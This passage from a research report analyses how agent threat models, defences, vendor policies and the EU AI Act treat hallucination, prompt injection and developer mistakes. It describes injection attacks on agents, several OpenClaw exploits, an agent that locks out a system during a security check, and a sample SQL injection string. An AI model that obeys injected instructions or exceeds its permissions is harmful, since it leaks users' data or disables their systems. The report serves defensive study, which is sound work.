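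Averaged over the four settings, task success fell from about 84% for the unprotected agent to about 50% for FIDES with its checks on. The paper calls this fall modest, but it is hard to call it that. The paper's headline figure, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks, compares it with an ordinary agent under the same checks. That is the right comparison for somebody who has already decided to enforce a policy, but the fall from the unprotected agent's success rate is more relevant to deciding whether to enforce one.

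A protected agent can complete more tasks with a better model. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. With policy checks off, FIDES using o1 was only 6.3% behind an ordinary agent using the same model. Both models are old now. Some failures happened because the model confused variable names, which current models would probably do less often. But the protection itself also blocks some tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a policy against injection has to forbid.

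The zero in the last column is more trustworthy than a filter's low score on a fixed list of attacks, because the policy check works regardless of how an attacker words an email. However, the check relies on fields being labelled correctly. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A real developer doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and one missed field could let an injection reach the planner as trusted text.

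Reruns of CaMeL differ on how much the defence reduces task success. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a collapse once the policy checks are on, while *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents that work together, calls the reduction comparatively modest. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 97 tasks without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. CaMeL completed 49. Both CaMeL and CaMeLoT blocked 17 harmless tasks, and in another 22 both allowed a plan that did not do what the user wanted. They didn't test an unprotected agent, so these figures don't show how much the defence reduced task success. The 22 failures do show that a plan can pass every security check and still be wrong.

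This loss in task success may not be permanent. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports that another system, RANDORI, achieves near-perfect security with a normal rate of task success. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL's loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

### The Rule of Two

Labelling every piece of data takes work, and some developers want a rule they can apply on paper. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

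- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- B: the agent can access private data or sensitive systems.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate with the outside.

Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session until injections can be reliably detected and refused. The properties are processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise it. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

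Meta applies the rule to an email bot that reads incoming mail (A), can access the user's inbox (B) and can send replies (C). The developer can remove A by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, B by giving it no private data, or C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The rebuilt assistant from earlier has A and B. It would also have C if its summaries could load outside images, which is easy to overlook.

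The Rule of Two is useful because a developer can apply it in a few minutes and it doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks. It is coarser than information-flow control. Under the rule, an agent that might touch both public and private code repositories needs supervision throughout. With Microsoft's labels, the same agent could work freely while it handled only public repositories, and the system would intervene when the agent tried to post private data after reading untrusted text.

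Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover hallucinations, other agent mistakes or excessive privileges. One of its examples is a programming agent that reads only trusted data but can change production systems with as little human intervention as possible. That agent satisfies the rule but could still delete a customer database by mistake. An agent with A and C has no private data to leak, but an injection could make it post insults or spam. The rule's protection also depends on how "trustworthy" is defined. Meta suggests treating close friends as trusted senders, but an attacker who takes over a friend's account would then bypass the rule.

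The Rule of Two addresses one of the three assumptions. A developer who follows it still needs least privilege, as Meta says, and a way to catch ordinary errors.

### Protecting the system from its developer

CaMeL, FIDES and the Rule of Two all need a developer to label data, write policies or classify an agent correctly. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular open-source agents that run on users' own computers: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Several of their protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities, and users needed detailed knowledge and careful configuration to run the agents safely. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that handled input, so an attacker who took over the input code could probably switch off the file access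 controls.

A design that expects developer misuse should therefore still be reasonably safe when the developer forgets something. Microsoft's release of FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model by default, but if a developer forgets to label a tool, it treats the tool's results as trusted and public. If the mail tool were unlabelled, strangers' emails would count as trusted and the clinic's letter would count as public, so both basic policies would fail. Microsoft has asked developers whether FIDES should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted. It probably should, because a developer quickly notices when a tool stops working but may never notice that a check is missing. For the same reason, it should probably treat unlabelled data as private.

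Narrow tools also limit what can go wrong. In OWASP's example, an agent needs to write its results to a file. A developer could let it run any operating-system command or give it a tool that only writes files. With the file-writing tool, the developer only has to specify which files the agent may write, rather than anticipate every harmful command.

The developer's tools can check some of the configuration automatically, much like the tests that programmers already run on every change. A build could fail if a tool has no label, if a login has a permission that no connected function uses, or if an agent has all of A, B and C without an approval step. These checks would have caught the email assistant's unused send function if the specification had limited the assistant to reading.

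It also helps if software can analyse a policy before anything runs. CaMeLoT could express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for tools with side effects in a form that a model checker can test in advance. The other six depended on facts that only exist while the agent is running, such as who can currently read a shared file. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, suggest a rule for agents that write new prompts for themselves or for other agents. Each new prompt may do only what the earlier prompt, the tool and the organisation all allow:

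new permissions = earlier permissions ∩ tool's permissions ∩ organisation's permissions

The intersection of several policies can't allow more than any one of them does, so permissions can never grow along the chain. The rule doesn't help if the first policy was too permissive. Rajagopalan's team claims to have detected every attack in its tests, but this needs independent confirmation because Rajagopalan works for a company that sells this kind of product.

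### From a request to a policy

Somebody has to write that first policy, and because an agent's task depends on its user, the policy has to be based on a request such as "let my doctor know about my results".

That sentence doesn't specify which doctor she means if she has several, whether to send the whole letter or only the conclusion, or whether she minds if a receptionist reads it. A policy has to settle all of this, because a reference monitor can only allow or deny. If the policy is too strict, the assistant can't do the job, and if it is too loose, the letter may reach somebody she didn't intend. A person would fill the gaps with what they know about the user, or ask her.

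A language model can also produce the policy, but that exposes the policy to hallucination and injection. Nikolaou and colleagues limit this risk by making the model choose from ten types of rule instead of writing formal rules directly. Ordinary software then rejects any rule that is malformed or names a tool that doesn't exist.

This catches nonsense but not a plausible misreading. One of their test requests asks the agent to check the transaction history and then change the password if something looks suspicious. Two of the available types of rule are:

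- After the check, a password change must remain possible.
- After the check, a password change must always follow.

Both rules are well formed, but only the first fits the request. The second would require the agent to change the password even if every transaction was harmless. Software can prove that a plan obeys whichever rule the model picks, but not that the model picked the right one, because only the English sentence states what the user wanted.

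Tasks also change while the agent works on them. The user may ask for help with a form, and the form may include an instruction to attach a certain document. Agents are useful partly because they can follow such instructions, so a policy can't forbid everything the user didn't mention. It has to specify which new instructions the agent may follow, and with what permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this to a web browser, which routinely loads new code from other sites. The browser can identify which site the code came from and run it in a restricted space, and the site's owner has decided what to include. But an agent usually has much weaker information about who wrote an instruction, and its model can't reliably keep one instruction from affecting another.

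The paper proposes that developers combine automatic policy writing with formal verification, which would find contradictions and forgotten cases. It treats whether a policy captures what people meant as an open research problem. Verification needs a precise specification to check the policy against, and writing that specification involves the same ambiguities as writing the policy.

Even a policy's designers can describe it imprecisely. Microsoft's announcement says that an agent cannot post a comment while any untrusted content is in scope. But in the example that follows, FIDES blocks the comment because it contains private data, and the settings shown for the comment tool mention only confidentiality. A developer who copied the example might be unsure whether FIDES would block an injected comment that contained only public information.

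The problem is much smaller for narrow tasks and grows with the range of things one agent is supposed to do. A rule such as "This assistant may read one mailbox and do nothing else" is easy to write and check. A company can also set fixed limits on every request, such as a ban on sending medical letters to new addresses, and leave the model to work within them.

### How far approval can be trusted

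When a policy can't settle a case, most designs ask the user, which doesn't help if she approves without reading.

Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", Meta warns of users who confirm warnings blindly, and Microsoft says that frequent approval "erodes vigilance". These concerns are plausible, but none of the three sources reports a measured rate at which people approve requests without reading them, so a designer can't tell whether people miss 2% of harmful requests or 80%.

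To measure users' attention, a company has to insert harmful test requests and count how many they approve, as in the table at the start. The overall approval rate can't measure it either, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a careful user should approve 99% of them, and a careless one might approve just as many. The company should also record how the share of test requests approved changes over weeks, since users are likely to read more carefully when they have just installed the assistant.

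The earlier example with invented numbers shows why users' attention would fade. With 1,000 legitimate messages a day and about 0.3 harmful ones, roughly one message in 3,300 was harmful. A user who approves ten messages a day would see a harmful one about once every eleven months. By then, she would have approved more than 3,000 in a row without harm. If a better model made harmful messages ten times rarer, she would have even less reason to read them.

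Designers can make the assistant ask for approval less often and give more information when it does. FIDES requires approval only when an action breaks a policy, so an assistant could send the summary to the user without asking, but ask before sending the clinic's letter to a new address. Microsoft suggests that the request should show where the untrusted data came from, or who would see the data for the first time. The user would have a better idea of what to check if the request read "This would show your test results to someone who has never received them" instead of "Send this message?"

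Asking for approval less often doesn't help if the policy fails to recognise dangerous actions. FIDES would not ask before the assistant confirmed the wrong day with the dentist. The user could require approval for every outgoing message, but then she would be back to reading ten a day. For actions she can undo, a delay may work better than a question. If the assistant holds each message for ten minutes and lists what is about to go out, she can cancel the mistaken confirmation if she looks in time, and her other mail goes out without her approval.

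## Which threat models, standards and laws make all three assumptions?

A paper might warn in its introduction that models hallucinate and then propose a defence that fails when they do. Counting the documents that mention hallucination, adversarial input and developer misuse would therefore exaggerate how common the three assumptions are. A stricter test is whether a system built to a document's requirements would still prevent or limit the harm if any of the three occurred.

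By this test, OWASP's entry on excessive agency makes all three assumptions. It assumes that models will fail with or without an attacker and that developers will connect tools that can do too much. Its remedies also overlap, so a read-only login to a mailbox prevents the model from sending email even if the developer leaves the send function in place.

### A guarantee for any model, on certain conditions

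Among the research papers, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* comes closest. Its case studies involve outside attackers, but its requirements apply equally to prohibited actions that result from model errors or from a model's own misaligned aims. One way to write its guarantee is:

If the trusted computing base works correctly and every action passes through the monitor, the system carries out only actions the policy allows, whatever the model outputs.

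"Every possible model output" includes a request to forward the clinic's letter to the wrong address, whether the model invented the address or a stranger's email caused the request. The guarantee therefore covers both hallucination and adversarial input, without requiring an estimate of how often either occurs. However, it covers only actions, so a summary that gives the wrong day for a dentist appointment doesn't violate any policy. The paper explicitly leaves reducing hallucination to others.

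Developer misuse can void the guarantee, since a bug the developer writes into the monitor makes the first condition false. If the developer instead writes a policy that allows mail to any address, the guarantee still holds, but the policy lets the letter reach the stranger.

The paper acknowledges in its section on limits that the guarantee depends on the policy, the trusted computing base and complete mediation. Designers who follow its "human weak link" principle should make fewer mistakes, but the guarantee holds only where they have made none that matter.

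Some defences against a faulty model also give a careless developer more places to make a mistake. Information-flow control adds the labels and the software that updates them to the trusted computing base. Several components, such as a tool gateway and a filter for outgoing traffic, may share the monitor's job, but only if together they check every action that matters for security.

The paper also proposes a way to define a correct policy. A request in ordinary language and a formal policy match if they agree about what to allow in every situation the system could reach. For a request such as "summarise my mail and keep it private", they would have to agree about the clinic's letter, a newsletter and a summary that appears on a shared screen. Nobody can check this directly, because the request is ambiguous, so the paper breaks the task into three research problems:

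- defining the terms in the request, such as "private", for the system in question
- restricting the request or the policy enough to make a check reliable
- building translators with a known limit on how far their policies can depart from the request.

These problems are unsolved, so a system's security still depends on somebody having interpreted the request correctly.

### The model as an untrusted user

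Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system and its model to the user. They want an agent to stay secure even if an attacker controls its model's output, just as an operating system should stay secure even if its user falls for a phishing email. They assume the attacker reaches the agent through a messaging channel or through something the agent uses, such as a website, a file or a skill (an add-on that teaches the agent a new task). The attacker knows the source code and default settings but has no direct access to the computer.

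Because the protections must work whatever the model writes, this threat model also covers hallucinated actions. However, the reason given for distrusting the model is that attackers can manipulate it, and all the tests use attacks. The comparison also shows a limit, because an operating system stops a user from reading other people's files but not from sending his own letter to the wrong person.

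On developer misuse, Pirch and colleagues go further than most researchers. They tested the agents with the recommended default settings wherever possible, because they think security shouldn't depend on the user's expertise. Of 16 attacks, all succeeded against OpenClaw, 11 against NemoClaw, and seven each against IronClaw and Nanobot. (Some attacks did not apply to IronClaw, and an attack counted as successful if it worked once in three tries.)

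Many of these attacks exploited developers' mistakes. OpenClaw's security audit, for example, looks for `eval`, a command that runs text as code, but detects it only if both of its brackets are on the same line. OpenClaw's developers had published a formal threat model, but Pirch and colleagues found wide gaps between the documented security plans and the software. Including a danger in a threat model therefore does not show that anyone has dealt with it.

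Nanobot's results are probably better than a careless user would get. Its sandbox, which limits the parts of the computer that the agent can reach, is off by default, but the researchers switched it on because the documentation recommends this. With the sandbox on, none of the five attacks on sandboxing worked.

In their threat model, Pirch and colleagues assume that pairing, the procedure that links a person's messaging account to the agent, is secure. They reason that an attacker who could impersonate a paired user would defeat every later protection. This is a sensible limit for a study, but a person can get pairing wrong.

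### Threat models with only an attacker

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also studies OpenClaw, and its threat model contains only attackers. One plants hostile content where the agent will read it, another distributes malicious plugins, and a third is a legitimate user of a shared system who tries to reach other people's data. The threat model assumes that the agent's core software, the host operating system, the servers that run the model and the model's parameters can be trusted.

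Their broader list of threats includes legitimate skills that expose passwords through careless handling, and users who switch off the sandbox or the check on plugin signatures. It also includes "context drift", in which an agent loses track of its task during a long session, even with no attacker. In one of their cases, somebody asked for a basic security check, and the agent changed the firewall and stopped services until nobody could reach the system, though each step seemed reasonable on its own. One of their proposed defences is for agents that hallucinate an unsafe plan from harmless input.

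Deng and colleagues therefore know about all three failures but put only one in their threat model. A threat model usually determines what people test, so a team that tested only against the three attackers could report that a defence works without learning whether it would have stopped the agent in the firewall case.

Their assumption that attackers cannot compromise the agent's core software (its trusted computing base) also looks doubtful. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw, a widely used product, and found that in at least one recommended configuration an outsider could overwrite the agent's own source code just by sending it messages. The two teams may have used different versions.

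*Beyond Handcrafted Security* has a narrower threat model and list of threats. The adversary controls one of four things: the user's task, something the agent reads, the agent's memory, or an installed skill. The paper assumes that the adversary cannot change the harness, which is the software that selects the model's input and turns its output into actions. None of the four scenarios includes honest errors or developer mistakes.

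The paper's defence, HARD, has a language model read the records of failed runs and rewrite parts of the harness. With HARD, 1.0% to 15.4% of attacks succeeded, depending on the scenario, compared with 13% to 66% for defences written by hand. But a language model now writes part of the trusted harness, and it could hallucinate a bad rule. In a deployed system, the records it reads would also contain attackers' text. Tests on attacks not used during development offer some reassurance about bad rules, but the threat model doesn't cover either problem.

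What researchers measure helps explain why they leave out honest errors. The paper counts successful attacks and measures how useful the agent is on ordinary tasks. If an agent deleted the wrong file with no attacker involved, that would presumably count as a failed task, not a security failure.

*What Guides the Agent?* (2026) makes the same choice explicit. Its trust model treats the user as trusted and everyone who supplies outside content or tools as untrusted. It describes the agent as "honest but vulnerable", meaning that the agent never intends to break the rules but may mistake malicious content for an instruction. An agent that invented the family doctor's address would be honest in this sense, but its error wouldn't come from malicious content. The trust model doesn't include the developer.

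*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes a much more pessimistic assumption about the model. The attacker writes the untrusted content and also chooses how the model goes wrong. One function, the parser, determines which content the model treats as instructions, and another, the oracle, determines when the model obeys them. In the email assistant example, the attacker could make the model obey a line in the third email and put the clinic's letter into the resulting tool call.

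A defence that withstands the attacker's best choice also withstands the same deviation when it happens by chance. But in this threat model, deviations start from content the agent has read, so a request that the language model made up without obeying any of that content would need a separate argument. The paper also excludes language models whose obedience depends on a secret or on the monitor's response. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no such exception.

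These papers seem fairly typical. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that researchers generally trust the developer's system prompt and the user's request, and distrust the results of tool calls. Most also trust the training data and the documents an agent looks up, although some threat models include attacks through these sources.

In this literature, "trusted" text mainly means text that the attacker didn't write, whether or not it is correct. Litvak's domain rule would count as trusted input in most of these threat models, even though it let through most of the phishing emails from attackers who had registered a matching domain.

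Lists of threats tend to be more complete than threat models. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* lists prompt injection, excessive agency and "overreliance", which means blind trust in a model's output. It sorts threats into conventional security categories and puts overreliance under tampering, even though a person can believe a hallucination without anyone having tampered with the system. Designers can use such a list to remember a danger, but not to work out which parts of the system must keep working when it occurs.

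### What a vendor agrees to fix

Software vendors' rules on which security reports they accept show which failures they consider their responsibility. Open WebUI is a program that people install to use language models through a web page. Its *LLM Output Unpredictability* describes hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection as inherent in language models, not as defects in Open WebUI's code. The policy excludes any report whose only impact is the model's output, including cases where somebody got the model to misuse a tool it was already allowed to use.

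A report is in scope when the model's output exposes a flaw in Open WebUI itself. Examples include an injection that runs code through one of its functions or gets around a permission check. In the policy, the project also promises that a model can never do more than the user it works for is allowed to do.

Suppose the email assistant ran on Open WebUI and forwarded the clinic's letter with a send tool that somebody had deliberately connected. Open WebUI would decline a vulnerability report, because the model only used a permission it had. OWASP would call the assistant vulnerable, because its task never needed the send function. Both positions are reasonable. OWASP judges the whole assistant, while Open WebUI judges only its own code and cannot know which tools a particular assistant needs.

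Open WebUI's policy accepts the assumptions about hallucination and adversarial input almost word for word, but divides responsibility for developer misuse. Open WebUI answers for its own programmers' mistakes. It provides filters and confirmation prompts, but the people who install the program must grant sensible permissions themselves. If they grant too many, the resulting harm is outside the policy's scope, and the policy names nobody else who would catch it.

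Anthropic made a similar distinction when it told OX Security that the behaviour of MCP's stdio mode was not a valid vulnerability. Microsoft did accept EchoLeak as a vulnerability, and fixed it. The difference fits Open WebUI's rule fairly well, because in EchoLeak the data left through Microsoft's own filters and approved addresses. These cases suggest that vendors readily accept that the model is unreliable but resist responsibility for what their customers build.

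### The EU AI Act

For high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act places most duties on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission says that the Act's definitions cover agents, though not as a separate category.

An email assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that sorts job applications would. If a software company builds such a system on another company's model and sells it to an employer, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

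The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an alert from a law firm, it took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave companies more time. The new dates, as listed in *Article 113 entry into force and application*, are:

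- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

The table shows the main duties of the provider and the assumption that each one reflects.

| Provision | What the provider must do | Assumption it reflects |
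|---|---|---|
| Article 15(4) | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Hallucination |
| Article 15(5) | Make the system resilient to outsiders who try to change its use, output or performance | Adversarial input |
| Article 9 | Assess the risks of intended use and of foreseeable misuse, and reduce them | Mistakes by deployers and users |
| Article 13 | Tell deployers how accurate and secure the system is, and what could go wrong | Hallucination, and mistakes by deployers |

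#### Errors and attacks

*Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, separates the first two failures by cause. Paragraph 4 applies if the system invents a qualification for a candidate. Paragraph 5 applies if a candidate hides an instruction in her application, because its examples include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", though it does not name prompt injection. Paragraph 5 refers to "unauthorised third parties", so it is less clear whether it covers a jailbreak by one of the employer's own staff.

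The provider has to prepare for both model mistakes and hidden instructions, so one control can serve both paragraphs. A rule that a person must confirm every rejection would help in either case. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), a legal analysis of these provisions, likewise interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to a system's performance.

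The Act requires an "appropriate" level of resilience, but how much is enough remains open. Nolte, Rateike and Finck find legal and practical difficulties that technical standards and official guidelines will have to resolve. *Article 9*, from the same edition, does at least require providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set beforehand, which makes sense only if the system will sometimes fail.

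#### What the Act means by misuse

The Act's "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is different from developer misuse. Article 3 defines it as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Because the provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents, this misuse is mostly something that deployers and users do with a finished system.

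For example, the employer would be misusing the system under the Act if it used the rankings of job applicants to decide which current staff to dismiss. If the software company had let the agent send rejections without review and described this in its instructions, it would have made a developer's mistake, but an employer who followed those instructions would not be misusing the system. Developer misuse and misuse under the Act overlap when the employer's own technicians configure the system. If they ignored the instructions and gave the agent write access to the personnel database, that would be both.

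Under Recital 65, one of the Act's explanatory notes, providers should consider uses that result from "readily predictable human behaviour". They should reduce the risks of such misuse but aren't required to train the AI system further to do so.

Article 9 itself is less clear about whether providers must reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 2(b) requires them to evaluate those risks, but paragraph 2(d) requires measures only against the risks identified under paragraph 2(a), which concerns intended use. Paragraph 5 then refers to reducing the risks identified and evaluated under paragraph 2 as a whole. The recital supports this broader reading, which is also more sensible, since there would be little reason to make providers evaluate a risk and then let them ignore it.

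Article 9 comes closest to the third assumption in its rules for choosing risk measures. Providers must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. Where they cannot eliminate a risk, they should add controls where appropriate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Throughout, they must consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer. A provider would have trouble meeting these requirements if it relied on a warning in the manual to prevent a mistake that a safer design could have removed.

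Article 9 is close to OX Security's argument about MCP that a vendor should design for the developers it actually has. But Article 9 protects deployers of high-risk systems, and a general software kit for connecting tools is probably not high-risk.

*Article 13* requires providers to give deployers instructions that include the system's measured accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, the risks of foreseeable misuse, and the measures for human oversight. The employer would then know that the system sometimes invents qualifications and could check them. This works only if somebody reads the instructions, which is one reason why Article 9 puts design first.

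These articles do not list the software company's own mistakes as a separate risk, although the provider's duties exist partly because providers make mistakes. The company must assess its own system, so an employee who forgot that the agent could send email might leave that risk out of the assessment too.

### How common the full set is

The table compares eight documents. "Partly" means that a document names the failure but relies on somebody to prevent it, or covers only some of its forms.

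| Document | Hallucination | Adversarial input | Developer misuse | What the document trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP on excessive agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Downstream systems that check permissions |
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | Yes, for actions | Yes | Partly: a design principle, but the guarantee needs a correct policy and monitor | Policy, monitor, operating system, isolation |
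| Pirch and colleagues | Yes, by implication | Yes | Partly: calls for secure defaults | Pairing, and the computer's protection from direct access |
| Deng and colleagues | Partly: in the list of threats only | Yes | Partly: in the list of threats only | Agent's core software, operating system, model servers and parameters |
| *Beyond Handcrafted Security* | No | Yes | No | Model parameters and harness |
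| *What Guides the Agent?* | No | Yes | No | User, and the agent's good intentions |
| Open WebUI | Yes | Yes | Partly: its own bugs, but not its customers' choices | Its access controls and isolation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 13 and 15 | Yes | Yes | Partly: foreseeable mistakes by deployers | The provider's own risk assessment |

All eight threat models, standards and laws cover adversarial input. Five also fully cover model failures that occur without an attacker, and a sixth does so in its list of threats. Only OWASP's entry fully covers developer misuse, so it is the only one that fully makes all three assumptions. Six do if partial coverage counts.

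These eight documents are a small, non-random sample, so they cannot show what share of all threat models make the three assumptions. They do suggest that it is accurate to say documents on language model security commonly recognise all three dangers, but too strong to say the same of threat models in the narrow sense, which specify what a defence must withstand. Those threat models commonly include the attacker, often include the faulty model, and seldom include the careless developer.

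Developer misuse is therefore the assumption most often missing. In the survey of prompt injection, researchers generally trust the system prompt, and the usual assumption under the Common Criteria is that administrators follow the rules.

The gap exists partly because security arguments usually start from the developer's rules, and probably also because researchers can measure how often an attack succeeds much more easily than how often a developer makes a mistake with permissions. Neither reason makes such mistakes less likely. If a team copied the threat model of *Beyond Handcrafted Security* for its email assistant, it would test four routes an attacker could take, but nothing in the threat model would prompt it to ask why an assistant that only summarises mail can also send it.

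## How does this compare with threat modelling for conventional software?

Security engineers worried about faulty components and careless colleagues long before language models, but their methods rest on widely different assumptions about what can be trusted.

### What the older methods trust

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out principles that agent designers still use, including least privilege and complete mediation. They considered accidents as well as attacks, and recommended least privilege partly because it limits the damage an error can do. They also recommended fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless somebody has granted it. Even so, they thought it extremely difficult to build a system that prevents all unauthorised acts.

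Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Agent designs built around a reference monitor depend on complete mediation as well as least privilege.

In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, Dolev and Yao (1983) trusted almost everything except the network. Their attacker can read, alter or replay any message, and can talk to anyone as an ordinary user. They assumed that nobody can break the encryption or tamper with the public list of encryption keys, and that honest users follow the protocol exactly.

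A protocol can fail even under these favourable conditions. One of their examples has two steps:

1. A encrypts a secret so that only B can read it, and sends it with the label "from A".
2. B confirms receipt by encrypting the same secret for the sender and returning it.

A saboteur, Z, intercepts A's message, changes the label to "from Z" and sends it on. B follows the rules and returns the secret encrypted for Z. Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted text fixes this. Surprisingly, adding another layer of encryption to the fixed version makes it breakable again.

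Much like an email assistant that forwards a letter for a stranger, B uses its own powers on an attacker's behalf. But B always follows a known rule, which let Dolev and Yao prove that the corrected protocol withstands anything their saboteur does, whereas nobody can write down such a rule for a language model.

STRIDE makes less favourable assumptions. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) proposed the method for Microsoft's software in *The threats to our products*, a memo that did not become public for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*. They defined a threat as any potential harmful occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", and listed coding errors among the causes. They also observed that when administrators misuse their full privileges, for example by browsing the web or opening untrusted documents while logged in with them, the misuse is more often unintentional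 than hostile. They thought software could only partly prevent this, so customers would have to set proper procedures.

Common Criteria evaluations usually assume that this problem won't arise. One Common Criteria profile, a set of security requirements for a category of products, assumes that the administrator "is not careless, willfully negligent or hostile". Its assumption about users excludes only wilful negligence and hostility, so the product has to cope with a careless user but not a careless administrator. Common Criteria's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2023) also assumes a trusted administrator.

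This is a reasonable way to evaluate a product, because an evaluator can test the software but not the staff of every future customer. The evaluator does not extend the same trust to the product's programmers, since finding their mistakes is part of the job. This division between administrators and programmers suits agents less well, because the person who builds an email assistant often fills both roles, writing some of its code and deciding what it may do.

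### STRIDE applied to the email assistant

*Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, explains how to use STRIDE. The designer draws a diagram of the people, programs, data stores and data flows in a system, marks the trust boundaries, and asks which threats apply to each element. All six kinds of threat can apply to a program. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service can apply to data stores and data flows, and spoofing and repudiation can apply to people and outside systems.

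The table applies the six categories to the original assistant, with its unnecessary send function.

| Category | Meaning | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger writes in the clinic's name, and the summary presents the message as the clinic's |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | If the mail tool can also delete, the model could erase messages |
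| Repudiation | Doing something and plausibly denying it | The letter went out under the user's name, and no log shows whether she or the assistant sent it |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to people who may not see it | The clinic's letter reaches a stranger |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A very long email fills the context window and crowds out the other messages |
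| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A stranger who may only write to the user gets the assistant to send mail as her |

These are good results for a method from 1999. It would probably also lead a careful team to examine the send function, since Kohnfelder and Garg warn about applications that open files with more access than they need.

Prompt injection fits several rows, because the stranger imitates the developer's instructions, changes the summary and gains the use of the user's rights. This overlap matters little, and Hernan and colleagues, who found the same overlap in ordinary software, advised readers not to worry too much about terminology.

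The diagram is harder to adapt, because a designer can draw a trust boundary between the stranger and the model but not inside the context window, where the stranger's text sits next to the developer's instructions. In a conventional program, the designer could split the component in two and put the boundary between the halves. CaMeL and FIDES do roughly this by using two models, but an assistant with one model has nowhere to put the boundary.

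STRIDE handles hallucinated actions better than hallucinated statements. If the model invents the family doctor's address and sends the letter there, the result is information disclosure, whatever the cause. But if the summary gives the wrong day for the dentist appointment, no category fits. The nearest is tampering, which threatens integrity. Hernan and colleagues define integrity as data changing only in appropriate ways and by appropriate people, and the dentist's email is unchanged in the mailbox. A designer who asks "who could change this data?" is unlikely to think of a model that misreports it.

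An ordinary bug that displayed the wrong day wouldn't fit STRIDE either. Designers who use STRIDE leave correctness to testing, which is sensible as long as the tests catch most such errors.

### Bugs and hallucinations

If a conventional mail program shows the wrong day for an appointment, a programmer can usually reproduce the error, find the faulty code and fix it. The programmer then adds a test so that the error doesn't return, and every customer gets the same fix.

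Repeatability is probably the smaller difference between bugs and hallucinations, though people often give it as the main one. Some ordinary bugs appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, and can take weeks to reproduce. Many hallucinations repeat reliably, as Spracklen and colleagues found with invented package names.

Correcting the error is the harder part. A programmer can fix a conventional bug by changing the code, but a model contains no line of code that sets the dentist's appointment to Tuesday. Its developers can retrain it, but that can make it worse at other things, as it did with DeepSeek Coder. Somebody who builds on a language model therefore mostly has to limit the damage that wrong answers can do.

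### SQL injection and prompt injection

SQL is a language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose that a website lets a user called Ana search her mail by sender, and builds the command by pasting her search term between quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM mail WHERE owner = 'ana' AND sender = '[search term]'`

In an SQL injection attack, a user searching her mail might type `' OR '1'='1`. The first quotation mark ends the search term early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns everyone's messages.

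The cure is a prepared statement, also called a parameterised query:

`SELECT * FROM mail WHERE owner = ? AND sender = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command first and fills in the values afterwards. It now treats Ana's search term only as a sender's name, and the search finds nothing.

Prompt injection, like SQL injection, turns data into instructions, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 against expecting a similar fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that a database treats commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Training a model to ignore instructions in data, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have as thorough a fix as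 prepared statements provide for SQL injection.

He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special rights that an outsider tricks into using those rights on the outsider's behalf, as Z did with B. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only make the trick less likely and less harmful when the deputy is a language model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may, in his view, be a bad use for a language model.

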